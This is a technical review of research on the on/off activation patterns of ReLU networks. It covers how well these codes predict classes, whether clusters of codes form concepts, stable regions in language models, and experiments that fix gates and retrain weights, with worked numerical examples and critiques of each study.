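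Late in training, a network's activations can gather tightly around one average per class, an effect called neural collapse. Almost any code would then reveal the class. But Göring and colleagues found that activations usually varied more within classes than between them. Assigning each test image to the nearest class average was correct at most about 70% of the time, while the networks were correct about 80% of the time. Full collapse therefore does not explain the codes' success. However, activations can group images of the same class locally without collapsing, and a code would preserve that grouping too.

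### One code per image

He and colleagues measured how often images share a code, expressed as a redundancy ratio, and how well simple algorithms recover classes from codes. Three hidden neurons allow at most eight codes, so the ratio for the 60,000 MNIST training images must be at least (60,000 − 8)/60,000, or 0.9999. In networks with one hidden layer, the measured ratio fell from nearly 1 with three neurons to almost 0 with 100.

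For larger networks trained on MNIST, He and colleagues classified the codes with k-NN and with K-means. K-means divides the codes into ten clusters without using labels, and they then gave each cluster the label that made it most accurate.

| Network | k-NN accuracy | K-means accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-18 | 99.33% | 99.95% |
| ResNet-34 | 99.49% | 99.66% |
| ResNet-18 | 99.32% | 98.96% |
| ResNeXt-26 | 99.24% | 98.31% |
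| DenseNet-28 | 98.59% | 69.87% |

K-NN worked well on DenseNet's codes, so neighbouring codes usually belonged to the same class, but the classes did not form ten compact clusters. If one class forms two distant groups and two other classes lie close together, k-means may split the first class and merge the other two. With equal class sizes, each merger lowers accuracy by ten percentage points, so three mergers would give an accuracy near 70%. The DenseNet was also much narrower than the other networks, with most of its convolutions producing 3 or 12 channels instead of 32 to 256.

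Logistic regression, which learns a weight for each bit, gave similar results to k-NN. In the one-layer MNIST networks, the accuracy of both methods rose from about 25% with the narrowest layers to more than 90% with the widest, while K-means reached only about 70%. In networks with five hidden layers trained on CIFAR-10, k-NN and logistic regression reached about 50%, close to the networks' own test accuracy. Regularisation methods such as weight decay had less effect than width, training time or the number of training images.

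### Where in the network the class appears

He and colleagues also compared the codes of individual layers, using CIFAR-10 networks with five hidden layers of 40 neurons. The first layer gave almost every image its own code, but those codes predicted the class poorly. In later layers, more images shared codes and classification improved. The last layer's code predicted the class about as well as the code of the whole network.

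A code can identify an image uniquely without being close to the codes of other images in its class, a distinction that the word "hash" can obscure. In the later layers, the codes lost some uniqueness but reflected class more strongly. Codes in a random network would also lose some uniqueness with depth, but pairs of images from the same class would not be especially affected.

In another experiment, He and colleagues replaced 10%, 20% or 30% of the MNIST training labels with random ones. The codes still predicted classes, though less well. The experiment does not show whether they still did so because of the remaining correct labels, the similarity between images, or both.

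He and colleagues also tried to train networks on images of random pixels, but training failed. After 500 epochs, or passes through the data, a network with 100 hidden neurons had a training accuracy of 11.24%, barely above its initial 10.92%. They conclude that the structure of the input data can drive how the codes are organised. But because the network learned almost nothing, the experiment cannot show what its codes would look like if it had memorised the labels.

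### The size of regions near the data

To measure the size of a linear region, He and colleagues introduced the stochastic diameter. They choose a random direction and find the longest line segment in that direction that fits inside the region. In the three-neuron example, the region with code 010 is a triangle with corners at (0.5, 0.5), (0.8, 0.8) and (0.2, 0.8). Its diameter is 0.6 horizontally and 0.3 vertically, but the distance from the point (0.5, 0.7) to the nearest boundary is only 0.1. The two measures can differ greatly because a point in a long region can still be very close to a boundary.

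He and colleagues averaged this diameter over the regions of 600 MNIST test images and found that it was smaller in wider networks. The diameters were more concentrated after 500 epochs of training than after ten. They were also generally smaller for digits than for random inputs. He and colleagues take this as support for their hypothesis that training shrinks regions near the data and has little effect on distant ones.

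The comparison with random inputs has a weakness. He and colleagues drew the random inputs from a ball of radius 1 around the origin, whereas a typical MNIST digit with pixel values between 0 and 1 is a vector of length about 9. The random inputs were therefore much closer to each other than the digits were. When a neuron has a large enough bias, all inputs near the origin fall on the same side of its boundary. This could explain both the large regions there and the redundancy ratio above 0.8, even if regions were small everywhere at the digits' distance from the origin. Showing that training leaves distant regions unchanged would also require measuring the same regions before and after training.

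### Codes before training

He and colleagues found that an untrained network with one hidden layer gave almost every MNIST image its own code, but those codes predicted the class poorly. Random hyperplanes are enough to produce unique codes. Two images 60 degrees apart share all 50 bits of a random code with probability (2/3)^50, or about one in 640 million. If all 1.8 billion pairs of training images were 60 degrees apart, only about three pairs would share a code, so a redundancy ratio near zero is not evidence of learning.

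The poor class accuracy is consistent with the hashing theorem, because short codes give imprecise estimates of angles. With 50 neurons, the standard error is about 12 degrees when the true angle is 60 degrees. Random codes of this length can differ for nearly all images and still not rank their similarities reliably. A much wider untrained layer might give considerably higher accuracy, so the result for narrow layers is weak evidence about how much class information the pixels contain.

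Training raised the accuracy without making the codes longer, and with a single hidden layer, only the learned boundaries can explain the improvement. The hashing account fails in this respect, because random boundaries would not have worked as well in these networks.

The evidence from deeper networks is less specific. Srivastava and colleagues saw class structure in an untrained first layer, which fits the hashing account. They saw none in the last hidden layer before training, and this suggests that the clear clusters there after training came from learning. However, the plots cannot show whether that layer's own boundaries helped form the clusters.

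### Beyond nearest neighbours

*ReLU Networks as Random Functions* works in the opposite direction, predicting codes from a class.

For each MNIST class, the 2025 paper models the images as a Gaussian distribution with the images' mean and covariance. An algorithm then estimates the most probable codes in a network with three hidden layers of 16 neurons. Loosening the threshold adds codes to the predicted set, which then contains the codes of more test images. Since a larger set can also include more codes from other classes, the share of test images whose codes fall in the set does not alone show how well the sets distinguish the classes.

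Bosca, Tanweer and colleagues (2025), in *Topological Signatures of ReLU Neural Network Activation Patterns*, tried to recover two classes from the arrangement of the regions. They built a graph with one node per code and linked two nodes if their codes differed in exactly one bit. They then divided the graph using its Laplacian, a matrix that has each node's number of links on the diagonal and −1 for each linked pair. The Fiedler vector, the eigenvector for the smallest nonzero eigenvalue, has one number for each node, and the sign of that number determines the node's group. This split tends to cut few links.

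For four regions in a row, the Fiedler vector is (0.65, 0.27, −0.27, −0.65), so the cut falls in the middle. Bosca and colleagues also tried a version that weights each region by one plus the number of training points in it. If the first region contains nine training points and the others none, the weights are 10, 1, 1 and 1, and the cut falls between the first and second regions. The weighted version therefore tends to balance the number of training points on each side instead of the number of regions. Neither version uses class labels to make the cut.

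They tested the unweighted and weighted partitions on two artificial two-dimensional datasets, using one small network for each dataset. The networks classified every training and test point correctly. For two concentric circles, the unweighted partition put 19.05% of the regions containing training data in the wrong class, which would be 4 out of 21. For two interlocking half-moons, it put 10% in the wrong class. The weighted partition made no errors on either dataset.

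This result needs a comparison with untrained networks, which the experiments do not include. Circles and half-moons are standard demonstrations for spectral clustering, a related method that can separate such shapes without a neural network by linking nearby data points. The weighted partition may have succeeded because the data had a gap between the classes. Bosca and colleagues acknowledge that they have not proved that their weighting approximates the best cut, and that large networks have too many regions for the method to be practical.

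Distances between codes can also misrepresent where regions lie. *The Space Between* (2025) points out that two regions' codes can be closer to each other than to the code of a region between them. This happens in the three-neuron network if we add two identical second-layer neurons with pre-activation f − 3. The point (1.45, 1) then has code 11111 and the point (1.2, 1.85) has code 01111, so they differ in one bit. The straight segment between them passes through a region with code 01100, which differs from those codes in three bits and two bits respectively. A nearest-neighbour search on codes would therefore rank the endpoints closer to each other than to points in that middle region.

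### What training on labels leads us to expect

All the image classifiers above learned from the same labels that researchers then recovered from their codes. Training adjusts the last hidden layer so that weighted sums of its outputs separate the classes. In a ReLU network, a neuron contributes to those sums only when it is on, so we would expect the on/off states to be related to the class. Successful classification shows that the bits retain class information, but not that a code is a unit of meaning or that the network relies on the code as a whole, as the maxout example shows.

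However, a network can fit its training labels without giving images of the same class similar codes. Göring and colleagues trained networks on house numbers and penalised them for giving images of the same class similar on/off states. With ReLU, SiLU and GELU activations, training accuracy stayed at 97% or higher, but test accuracy fell sharply. For SiLU it fell to about 40%, compared with about 83% for a network of the same size trained normally.

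Göring and colleagues conclude that similar codes within a class are necessary for generalisation, but they acknowledge that the penalty may affect other properties. Pushing the on/off states apart in every layer also changes the real-valued activations, so the experiment does not show that the on/off states alone caused the damage.

Codes can also become useful without labels. *Unsupervised Representation Learning via Neural Activation Coding* trains a network so that its activation patterns stay informative about the input despite noise. The resulting codes performed as well as or better than recent alternatives on CIFAR-10 image retrieval. Because the training acted directly on the codes, this result does not show what ordinary training produces.

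A more demanding test is whether the codes capture distinctions that the training labels omit. For example, a network could be trained only to separate animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10. If its codes separated cats from dogs better than random codes computed from the same layer's inputs, the learned boundaries would hold information about a distinction that was not in the labels.

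## Grouping patterns into concepts without labels

To look for distinctions beyond the training labels, researchers can group similar codes and then check what the inputs in each group have in common. Black and colleagues published this approach in September 2022 on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. They applied it to InceptionV1, an image classifier, and GPT2-small, a language model. They suspected that single neurons and directions, the usual units for describing a network, were the wrong ones.

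### Why not neurons or directions

One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to both dog noses and metal poles. A neuron in GPT2-Medium responds to commas in lists, adjectives such as "small" and "tired", and some prepositions. Researchers call neurons with several unrelated meanings polysemantic. To avoid relying on these neurons, researchers often look for directions instead. A direction is a weighted combination of neurons that, taken together, may represent one feature.

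Directions have a similar problem when a layer represents more features than it has neurons. Suppose two neurons represent three features, with directions 120 degrees apart. An input with only the first feature, at strength 1, gives readings of 1, −0.5 and −0.5 along the three directions. The two negative readings are interference from the first feature, and they become zero if each reading feeds a ReLU neuron in the next layer. Keeping the features apart therefore depends on which neurons are off, and a list of directions doesn't include that information.

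The length of an activation vector also affects its meaning. When Black and colleagues scaled up the hidden activations for a photograph of a cougar, the network classified it as a cheetah. In a purely linear network, scaling would multiply every class score by the same factor and leave the ranking unchanged. A direction in a ReLU network can therefore keep its meaning only within some range of lengths, and the directions view does not specify that range.

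Black and colleagues propose treating a group of neighbouring linear regions as a feature. Two neighbouring regions have codes that differ in one bit, so their affine maps should be similar unless some weights are unusually large. On this view, the Hamming distance between two inputs' codes indicates how differently the network transforms them.

However, boundaries differ in how much they change the map. In the three-neuron network, crossing the boundary of the first, second or third neuron changes the slope of the output by a vector of length 1.41, 2.83 or 1, respectively. If the second neuron's output weight were 200 instead of 2, that second length would be 283, but the codes would still differ in only one bit. Sharkey, one of the paper's two lead authors, acknowledged this in the forum discussion. He suggested measuring the difference between two regions' weight matrices by its Frobenius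 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and noted that this norm can be arbitrarily large.

### Single-meaning regions

The first prediction is that a direction with several meanings overlaps several groups of regions, each with one meaning. Suppose dog noses produce activations near (4, 1) and metal poles near (1, 4). The direction (1, 1) gives a reading of about 5 for both. A next-layer neuron with pre-activation x1 − x2 is on for noses and off for poles, so their on/off codes differ even though their readings along (1, 1) are about the same.

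Single regions are too small to serve as concepts. Among 220,738 samples, *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) counted 67,313 different codes in the first ReLU layer of a two-layer transformer and 145,834 in the second. To get larger units, Black and colleagues used HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense groups of points.

They first clustered real-valued activations. For InceptionV1, each point was the vector of channel values at one fixed position in the image. For GPT2-small, each point was one token, a word or piece of a word, from the Pile, a large text collection. They took six tokens from each sequence of 1,024 and recorded all 3,072 neurons in an MLP layer. They then reduced each GPT2-small value to a bit and repeated the clustering using the Hamming distance. Some of these binary codes covered several layers, such as the last three, which have 9,216 MLP neurons. GPT2-small uses the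 smooth GELU activation, so its codes do not mark exact linear regions.

Both versions produced clusters with recognisable themes. Clusters of codes in early layers grouped "http" with "https", while those in later layers grouped different terms for the patients in a medical trial. Other code clusters contained decimal points, spans of time, and references to figures and tables.

Black and colleagues were mildly surprised that clustering still worked without activation magnitudes. They explain that a code, the pattern of which neurons are on or off, confines the activations to a small region and so retains much of the information about magnitude. Random hyperplanes would do the same, so clustering the codes may only reproduce groups that already existed in the real-valued activations. Black and colleagues themselves expect any algorithm that groups sufficiently close activations or codes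 to find single-meaning clusters.

They also compared the clusters with directions in layer 4 of GPT2-small. They found 64 directions using non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates the activations as sums of a few non-negative components. For each direction, they ranked tokens by the cosine similarity between the token's activation vector and the direction, then checked which code clusters the top tokens belonged to. Most directions had a single meaning, and InceptionV1 gave similar results. They concluded that some directions keep their meaning across all the regions in a layer.

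This test does not settle the first prediction, which concerns directions with several meanings. A reader on the forum argued that any useful network should give similar inputs similar activation vectors, so finding meaningful clusters of whole vectors is unsurprising. Meaningful clusters along one polysemantic direction would be much stronger evidence. A direct test could take the neuron that responds to both dog noses and metal poles and check whether the two kinds of image fall into different code clusters.

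### What inspecting examples can establish

Black and colleagues named the clusters by reading or viewing the examples in them. They report that most clusters had one meaning, but they give no count and no ratings by people who did not know how the examples were grouped. They chose the image clusters shown in the paper at random from those with enough images. Sharkey said there were no plans to release the code because much of it relied on internal infrastructure. Without the code, it is hard for others to examine the remaining clusters.

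Readers can inspect a cluster's displayed examples and confirm that they share a property, but several labels may fit them equally well. Black and colleagues label one activation cluster "multiples of ten", but every passage shown for it is an exercise in rounding numbers. In a cluster for "is" and its contraction, three of the five passages come from the same dialogue. Grouping text by token would also produce clusters for decimal points or forward slashes, without any neural network. Raters could test for this by judging a mix of clusters from GPT2-small, token identity, random codes and an untrained model, without knowing the source of each.

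*Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) divides each neuron's activations into ranges and uses an algorithm to label each range with a combination of concepts. As a baseline, it runs the algorithm on random activations to find the labels given by default. A range with one of these labels does not count as specialised. In the paper's manual inspection of 128 neurons, about 85% responded to unrelated concepts somewhere in their activation range. Earlier research that considered only the highest activations had found this for 31%. An on/off bit merges all the ranges above zero, so a single bit is unlikely to have one meaning.

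*Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) groups words and contexts by their signs along the leading directions of a language model's learned representation, rather than by the states of neurons. The individual directions had no clear meaning, but some combinations of signs did. For example, contexts ending in "want to" or "have to" shared a pattern of five signs with infinitive verbs. Only some of the clusters were interpretable.

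*Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) avoids hand labels by labeling each linear region with the output class that the network assigns there. These labels are objective, but they cannot reveal a concept that the output classes leave out.

### Whether directions explain the same clusters

In the example of noses at (4, 1) and poles at (1, 4), the direction (1, −1) gives 3 for noses and −3 for poles. A better choice of direction therefore separates the two concepts without using linear regions.

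*Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (2023) applies clustering to a trained image classifier, Inception V3. The method collects images that strongly activate a neuron, clusters their real-valued activations with k-means, and computes one direction per cluster. For a polysemantic neuron, it found two directions, each responding to one of the neuron's concepts. For a neuron that responded to elliptical shapes, it found only one. Clustering can therefore be a way to find directions rather than a replacement for directions.

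Another reader on the forum pointed out that transformers rescale their internal vectors before each layer uses them. If meaning depended on a vector's exact region, rescaling could change the meaning by moving the vector into another region, so training should favour meaningful directions. Sharkey found this reasonable but said that both directions and regions could be meaningful. If every boundary passed through the origin, scaling a vector would never change its code, and regions would essentially be directions. He added that the layers are still nonlinear, so an explanation probably has to account for that somewhere.

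There is some evidence that common methods for finding directions miss certain concepts. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) examines sparse autoencoders, which describe each activation vector using a few directions from a large learned set. Existing autoencoders failed to recover concepts that were not linearly separable, while a new design that allowed for them recovered some. This weakens the claim that simple directions are enough, but does not show that clusters of on/off codes would have found the missing concepts.

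### Whole clusters and their parts

A third reader asked how linear regions could help isolate what photographs of sunny days have in common and apply it to a photograph of a duck. If directions represent concepts, one could add a "sunny" direction to the duck's activation vector. A cluster instead represents a whole combination, such as a duck on a sunny day. Describing ten objects in five kinds of weather would take 50 clusters but only 15 directions, one for each object and each kind of weather.

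Sharkey replied that clustering does not break features into parts, because a small region can have one meaning at one level of description, such as "duck on a sunny day", and still combine several features. He suggested looking for directions in the space of codes, so that several could apply to one input. He expected these directions to interact in ways that simple addition would not capture. He later worked on decomposing a network's parameters instead of its activations, as he explained in the AXRP podcast interview *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition* (2025).

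### What random networks show

Every ReLU network has linear regions, even before training, so their existence is not evidence that they are meaningful. Black and colleagues compared trained networks with untrained ones when they measured boundaries, but they report no such comparison for the clusters.

*Look, Listen and Learn* (2017) compared real-valued features in trained and untrained networks. The trained network had learned to judge whether a video frame and a sound belonged together, without labels for the actions shown. Its vision and audio parts had units with a strong preference for 10 and 11 of 34 action classes respectively, compared with one class each in the untrained network. Plots showed class clusters only for the trained network. However, the untrained network's two parts scored 0.204 and 0.219 on a measure of clustering, compared with 0.165 for random assignments, so weak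 class structure can exist even when a plot shows no clusters.

*Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) reports a stricter control, though only for single neurons and artificial data. In small trained networks, many neurons specialised in one of 25 input clusters. When the researchers randomised the directions of the relevant weights but kept their lengths, almost no neurons met the same threshold for specialisation.

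### Boundaries between images

The second prediction is that a trained network has more boundaries between inputs with different meanings. Black and colleagues argue that networks need nonlinearities to separate classes that a linear map cannot. Suppose inputs at −1 and 1 belong to class A and an input at 0 belongs to class B. No single threshold separates the classes, but the sum of two neurons, relu(x) + relu(−x), is 1 for both A inputs and 0 for B. Both neurons switch at 0, where the class B input is, so a boundary can help separate classes without lying between them.

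Black and colleagues measured density by dividing the Hamming distance between two images' codes by the Euclidean distance between their activation vectors in InceptionV1. In the three-neuron network, the points (2, 1) and (1, 2) differ in one bit and are 1.41 apart, giving a density of 0.71. The points (1, 2) and (0.2, 0.1) differ in three bits and are 2.06 apart, giving a density of 1.46. The division is necessary because the activation vectors of images from different classes also tend to be further apart.

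In the trained network, the density was lower between images of the same class than between images of different classes. The difference was small but very unlikely to be due to chance, and it grew in layers closer to the output. The untrained network did not show this difference.

However, dividing by Euclidean distance does not fully correct for geometry. For vectors of equal length in an untrained network with wide layers and no biases, the expected distances from the random-layer formula give a first-layer density about 10% higher for vectors 90 degrees apart than for vectors 30 degrees apart. In the second layer, it is about 7% lower. Small differences can therefore arise in either direction without any learned boundaries. The untrained network is also a weak baseline, since Black and colleagues found that different inputs to it converged on the same output. Keeping the trained activations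 and randomising only the later layers would be a better test.

Black and colleagues also moved in steps from one image's activation vector to another's, estimating the local boundary density at each step from 150 nearby sampled points. On one path from an early layer, the density was highest where the predicted class changed most often, but they call the trend relatively weak. Averaged over 200 pairs of images, the density in early layers rose about halfway along the path. They suggest that the path leaves the range of typical activations there, which would explain the rise without a boundary between meanings. In later layers, the density fell and the curve became flatter.

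### Scaling a direction

The third prediction is that a direction loses its meaning when scaling takes the activation vector through a dense set of boundaries. Black and colleagues scaled the activations of images in an early layer of InceptionV1 and tracked the boundary density and the class scores. The density peaked about halfway between the original vector and the origin. The peak also appeared for directions made of random noise, but not in an untrained network.

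When they scaled the vectors up, the predicted class often changed even though the density was low. They conclude that boundaries may mark the lower end of a direction's normal range but not the upper end, and that the prediction is only partly supported. Sharkey clarified that the boundaries extend beyond the dense shell around the origin, which is an area that many of them pass through.

In the three-neuron network, the predicted class can change without the input crossing a boundary. Scaling (2, 1) by a factor t gives the point (2t, t), which crosses its last two boundaries at t = 1/3 and t = 0.8. After that, the network's output is 6t − 1.2. If a competing class has a fixed score of 10, the prediction changes at t = 1.87, well inside region 111. Competing scores can change order within one linear region because they have different slopes and constants.

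### Larger regions with similar outputs

Boundaries that matter to the output may enclose many linear regions. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) tested this in the Qwen2 and OLMo language models. They took the last token's internal vector after the first layer for each of two prompts, and changed one vector into the other in small steps. After each step, they ran the remaining layers and measured how much the output had changed.

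For prompts ending in "the street was very" and "the street was in", the output barely changed at first, then jumped, then barely changed again. For prompts ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed gradually. Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jumps were sharper in larger models and sharpened during training. Randomly initialised models showed almost linear changes, so the architecture alone does not explain the jumps.

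Janiak and colleagues interpret the flat parts as stable regions and suggest that these regions correspond to differences in meaning. But the prompt pairs with the smallest maximum slope consistently ended in the same token, while the pairs with the largest ended in different tokens. A vector taken at the last token after only one layer still depends heavily on that token, so the regions may reflect the token's identity more than the meaning of the whole prompt.

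To compare stable regions with linear regions, they checked the signs of the 4,864 gates in the last layer of Qwen2-0.5B at both ends of a path that usually crossed one stable boundary. Hundreds or thousands of signs differed. They infer that a stable region contains many linear regions, but the count does not show where on the path the signs changed. If most changed at the jump, the stable boundary would be a dense band of sign changes, much as Black and colleagues' second prediction implies. If they changed steadily along the path, most would have little effect on the output. Recording the signs at every step would show which of these happens.

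## Experiments that fix the on/off states and retrain the weights

The maxout results show that codes can predict an image's class even when the network does not use them. Researchers can test how much of a network's ability depends on its on/off states by taking the states from one network, holding them fixed, and training a second network's weights from scratch under those states. If the second network does well with states from a trained network and worse with states from a random one, training changed the states in a way that helps the second network.

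### Splitting a neuron in two

A ReLU neuron without a bias uses one weight vector w for two jobs. The sign of w·x determines whether the neuron is on, and the value of w·x is its output when it is. Fiat, Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2019), in *Decoupling Gating from Linearity*, give each job its own vector. Their gated linear unit, or GaLU, computes

g(x) = 1[u·x ≥ 0] (w·x).

The first factor, called the gate, is 1 if u·x is zero or more and 0 otherwise. With u = (1, −1) and w = (3, 0.5), the input (2, 1) gives u·x = 1, so the gate is on and the output is 6.5. The input (1, 2) gives u·x = −1, so the output is 0, although w·x is 4. If u and w are equal, the unit is an ordinary ReLU neuron.

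Gradient descent cannot train u because a tiny change in u almost never flips the gate, so the gradient is zero. Fiat and colleagues instead draw u at random and train only w. In a network with one hidden layer, each neuron that is on passes on a copy of the input, and the output is a weighted sum of these copies. Finding the best weights becomes a convex problem, like linear regression.

Random gates reduced performance surprisingly little in these experiments. One task was to memorise random labels for m examples in d dimensions, using k neurons and so kd trainable weights. When there were too few weights to memorise everything, the GaLU network's error was about 1 − kd/m, where 1 is the error from always guessing the average label. The ReLU network's error never fell below 1 − 2kd/m. With 10,000 examples, 100 dimensions and 25 neurons, these values are 0.75 and 0.5. Learning the gates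 therefore helped no more than doubling the number of neurons. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images, ReLU networks did only slightly better than GaLU networks.

Fiat and colleagues also prove that if a ReLU network's weights stay close to their random starting values, the best GaLU network with random gates is nearly as good. They study only networks with one hidden layer and do not claim that the two kinds are equivalent in general.

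*A Recovery Guarantee for Sparse Neural Networks* (2025) states that such gated networks can express the same functions as ReLU networks. Its theory uses every possible set of gates, but its experiments use a random sample. In that paper, "activation pattern" means which training examples switch on a given neuron, not which neurons a given example switches on.

### Path features

In *Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel*, Lakshminarayanan and Singh (2020) study deeper networks by breaking them into paths. A path starts at an input coordinate, passes through one neuron in each hidden layer and ends at the output. Its path feature equals the input coordinate if every neuron on the path is on, and 0 otherwise. Its path value is the product of the weights along the path. Multiplying each path's feature by its value and adding the results over all paths gives the network's output.

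Take a network with two neurons, A and B, and output

f = 2 relu(x1 − x2) + 3 relu(x2).

It has three paths, because B has no connection to x1.

| Path | Path value | Feature at (3, 1) | Feature at (1, 2) | Feature at (1.6, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 → A → output | 1 × 2 = 2 | 3 | 0 | 1.6 |
| x2 → A → output | −1 × 2 = −2 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| x2 → B → output | 1 × 3 = 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.2 |

At (3, 1) the sum is 3 × 2 − 1 × 2 + 1 × 3 = 7, which matches the formula for f. At (1, 2) neuron A is off, which removes two of the three paths, so the output is 2 × 3 = 6.

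### The path kernel

A kernel is a function that measures how similar two inputs are. The path kernel multiplies the two inputs' features path by path and adds up the products. For (3, 1) and (1, 2) it gives 0 + 0 + 2 = 2. For (3, 1) and (1.6, 0.2) it gives 4.8 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 5.2. The ordinary dot product is 5 for both pairs. The path kernel differs between the pairs because the first pair shares one active path and the second shares three.

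In a fully connected network, the same number of paths active for both inputs starts at every input coordinate, so the kernel is the dot product of the inputs multiplied by that number. Lakshminarayanan and Singh (2021), in *Disentangling deep neural networks with rectified linear units using duality*, point out that this number is the product of each layer's count of neurons that are on for both inputs. Differences in overlap therefore grow with depth. Suppose every input switches on 50 of the 100 neurons in each layer. If one pair of inputs shares 40 active neurons per layer and another shares 25, the first pair has 1.6 times as many shared paths after one layer and about 6.6 times as many after four.

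The 2020 paper proves that when the gates are fixed, gradient descent gives the same result as a kernel method that uses this kernel. That method predicts a new input's label from the training examples using only the kernel's similarities. The theorem assumes infinitely wide layers and random initial weights that are independent of the gates. In this limit, what the network can learn from its training labels depends only on the inputs and their codes.

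With random gates, the codes add nothing to the angles between inputs. For one wide random layer and inputs of length 1, Fiat and colleagues derive the kernel per neuron as

cos θ × (π − θ)/2π,

which is 0.167 for inputs 60 degrees apart and 0.361 for inputs 30 degrees apart. A network with fixed random gates therefore extends the random-hyperplane baseline from a single layer's code to a whole network.

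### Random gates, copied gates and ordinary training

Lakshminarayanan and Singh built pairs of networks with the same architecture, a gating network and a weight network, which both receive the image. The gating network computes its on/off states as usual, and each of its neurons determines whether the matching neuron in the weight network is on or off. The weight network produces the prediction and always starts from random weights.

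In the random condition, the gating network is never trained. In the copied condition, it is a ReLU network that was trained on the task and then frozen. The third condition is an ordinary ReLU network. The MNIST networks had four hidden layers of 128 neurons. The CIFAR-10 networks had four convolutional layers and a fully connected layer of 256 neurons. One version of the CIFAR-10 network also averaged each channel over all image positions after the convolutions (global average pooling). The table gives test accuracy averaged over five runs for two standard training algorithms, SGD and Adam. The last column shows how much of the accuracy gap between random gates and ordinary training the copied gates closed.

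| Dataset and network | Algorithm | Random gates | Copied gates | Ordinary training | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | SGD | 95.85% | 97.10% | 97.85% | 63% |
| MNIST, fully connected | Adam | 96.02% | 97.82% | 98.14% | 85% |
| CIFAR-10, no pooling | SGD | 58.92% | 63.06% | 67.02% | 51% |
| CIFAR-10, no pooling | Adam | 64.86% | 71.40% | 72.43% | 86% |
| CIFAR-10, pooling | SGD | 67.36% | 78.52% | 78.90% | 97% |
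| CIFAR-10, pooling | Adam | 67.09% | 79.68% | 80.32% | 95% |

Copied gates beat random gates in every row. On MNIST the two differ by less than two points, which fits Fiat and colleagues' finding that random gates reduce performance only slightly. On CIFAR-10 with pooling, the difference is more than 11 points.

Lakshminarayanan and Singh's conclusion that almost all the useful information is in the gates fits the networks with pooling well, but without pooling and with SGD, copied gates closed only half the gap. In the same setting, a gating network trained together with the weight network reached 63.21%, so the shortfall may have arisen because splitting the job between two networks made training harder, not because the gates lacked information. On the network with pooling, training both together reached 77.12% with Adam, below copied gates but 10 points above random ones. *Deep Gated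 Networks* (2020) likewise found that learned gates generalised better than fixed, unlearned ones.

The reported figures are each run's best test accuracy, which makes them somewhat optimistic. Because this bias applies to every condition, it is unlikely to explain gaps of 11 points.

A second comparison in the same paper is weaker. In earlier work by other researchers, the kernel that describes an infinitely wide convolutional network scored 77.43% on CIFAR-10. Random gates scored lower than this and copied gates scored higher, so Lakshminarayanan and Singh argue that learning the gates explains why finite networks outperform the infinite one. However, the finite network in the earlier work reached 83.30%, while theirs reached 80.32%. The networks or their training must have differed, and the copied gates' lead of about two points over the kernel could come from that difference.

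### Gates taken at different times

Lakshminarayanan and Singh measured how useful the gates were at different stages of training. They trained the pooled network for 60 epochs, copied its gates after every ten, and trained a new weight network for each copy. Accuracy rose steadily from 72% with gates from epoch 10 to 79.43% with gates from epoch 60.

*Regime Change Hypothesis* (2026) reports that on/off states tend to stabilise earlier in training than weights do. Srivastava and colleagues also saw few state changes after the first passes through MNIST. If the same was true of the CIFAR-10 network, then relatively few state changes after epoch 10 added about seven points.

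Lakshminarayanan and Singh also tracked how well the path kernel matched the labels in a network that separates handwritten 4s from 7s. They measured the match with yᵀH⁻¹y, where y lists the labels as −1 or 1 and H is the matrix of kernel values, rescaled so that its diagonal sums to 1. A lower value means a better match. For example, with one image of each digit, both diagonal entries could be 0.5. If the kernel value between the two images is 0.25, the result is 2/(0.5 − 0.25) = 8. If the images have no active path in common, the kernel value between them is 0 and the result is 2/0.5 = 4.

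On 200 images, this quantity fell during training. The pixels stayed the same, so the fall must come from changes in the codes. Training altered which images shared active paths in a way that fitted the labels.

### What comes along with copied gates

In late layers, the copied gates might work no better than gates set by random hyperplanes applied to the features that earlier layers learned. The random condition does not rule this out, because it removes both the learned features and the learned boundaries. A further experiment could keep the trained network's features and use random hyperplanes to set each layer's gates. If accuracy stayed near 80%, the learned boundaries would matter only for producing the features.

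Copied gates may also encode the image's class. Nearest-neighbour search on last-layer codes already comes close to a network's own accuracy, so a new set of weights could do well by decoding the class from the gates. Lakshminarayanan and Singh showed in 2021 that the weight network can work without the image. They replaced its input with a constant 1, which made it a deep probe whose only information about the image came from the gates. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 did not differ significantly.

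In this test, they trained both networks together, using soft gates that vary between 0 and 1. Each gate equals 1/(1 + exp(−10h)), where h is the pre-activation, so an h of 0.1 gives a gate of 0.73 and an h of 1 gives almost exactly 1. Soft gates keep some information about magnitude when h is near 0, so the result does not show that the on/off states alone are enough.

The order of the layers did not matter either. In a network with four convolutional layers, they applied the gating network's layers of gates to the weight network's layers in a different order and trained the pair in that arrangement. On average, the 23 possible rearrangements did not reduce accuracy significantly. This is what the path kernel predicts for fully connected networks, because the kernel is a product and does not depend on the order of its factors. Lakshminarayanan and Singh (2022), in *Explicitising the Implicit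 Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks via Duality*, report both findings again.

### Gates without nonlinear features

In one variant, the deep linearly gated network, gates cannot inherit nonlinear features from earlier layers. The gating network has no ReLUs, so every pre-activation is a linear function of the image. The gates still switch the neurons of a separate weight network, but each gate depends on one flat boundary in the space of images, and training can improve the gates only by moving these boundaries.

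For two large architectures, VGG-16 and ResNet-110, Lakshminarayanan and Singh report that such networks kept at least 83.78% of the ordinary network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Random gates kept a similar share, 83.5% (67.09/80.32), in the 2020 experiment with pooling and Adam, although the architectures differ, so the two percentages are not directly comparable. Without a random-gate result for VGG-16 and ResNet-110, we can't tell much from the 83.78% figure about how much the learned flat boundaries contribute. A gating network with ReLUs lowered accuracy by only about three points compared with ordinary training, much less than a linear one did, so nonlinear features in the gating network seem to matter.

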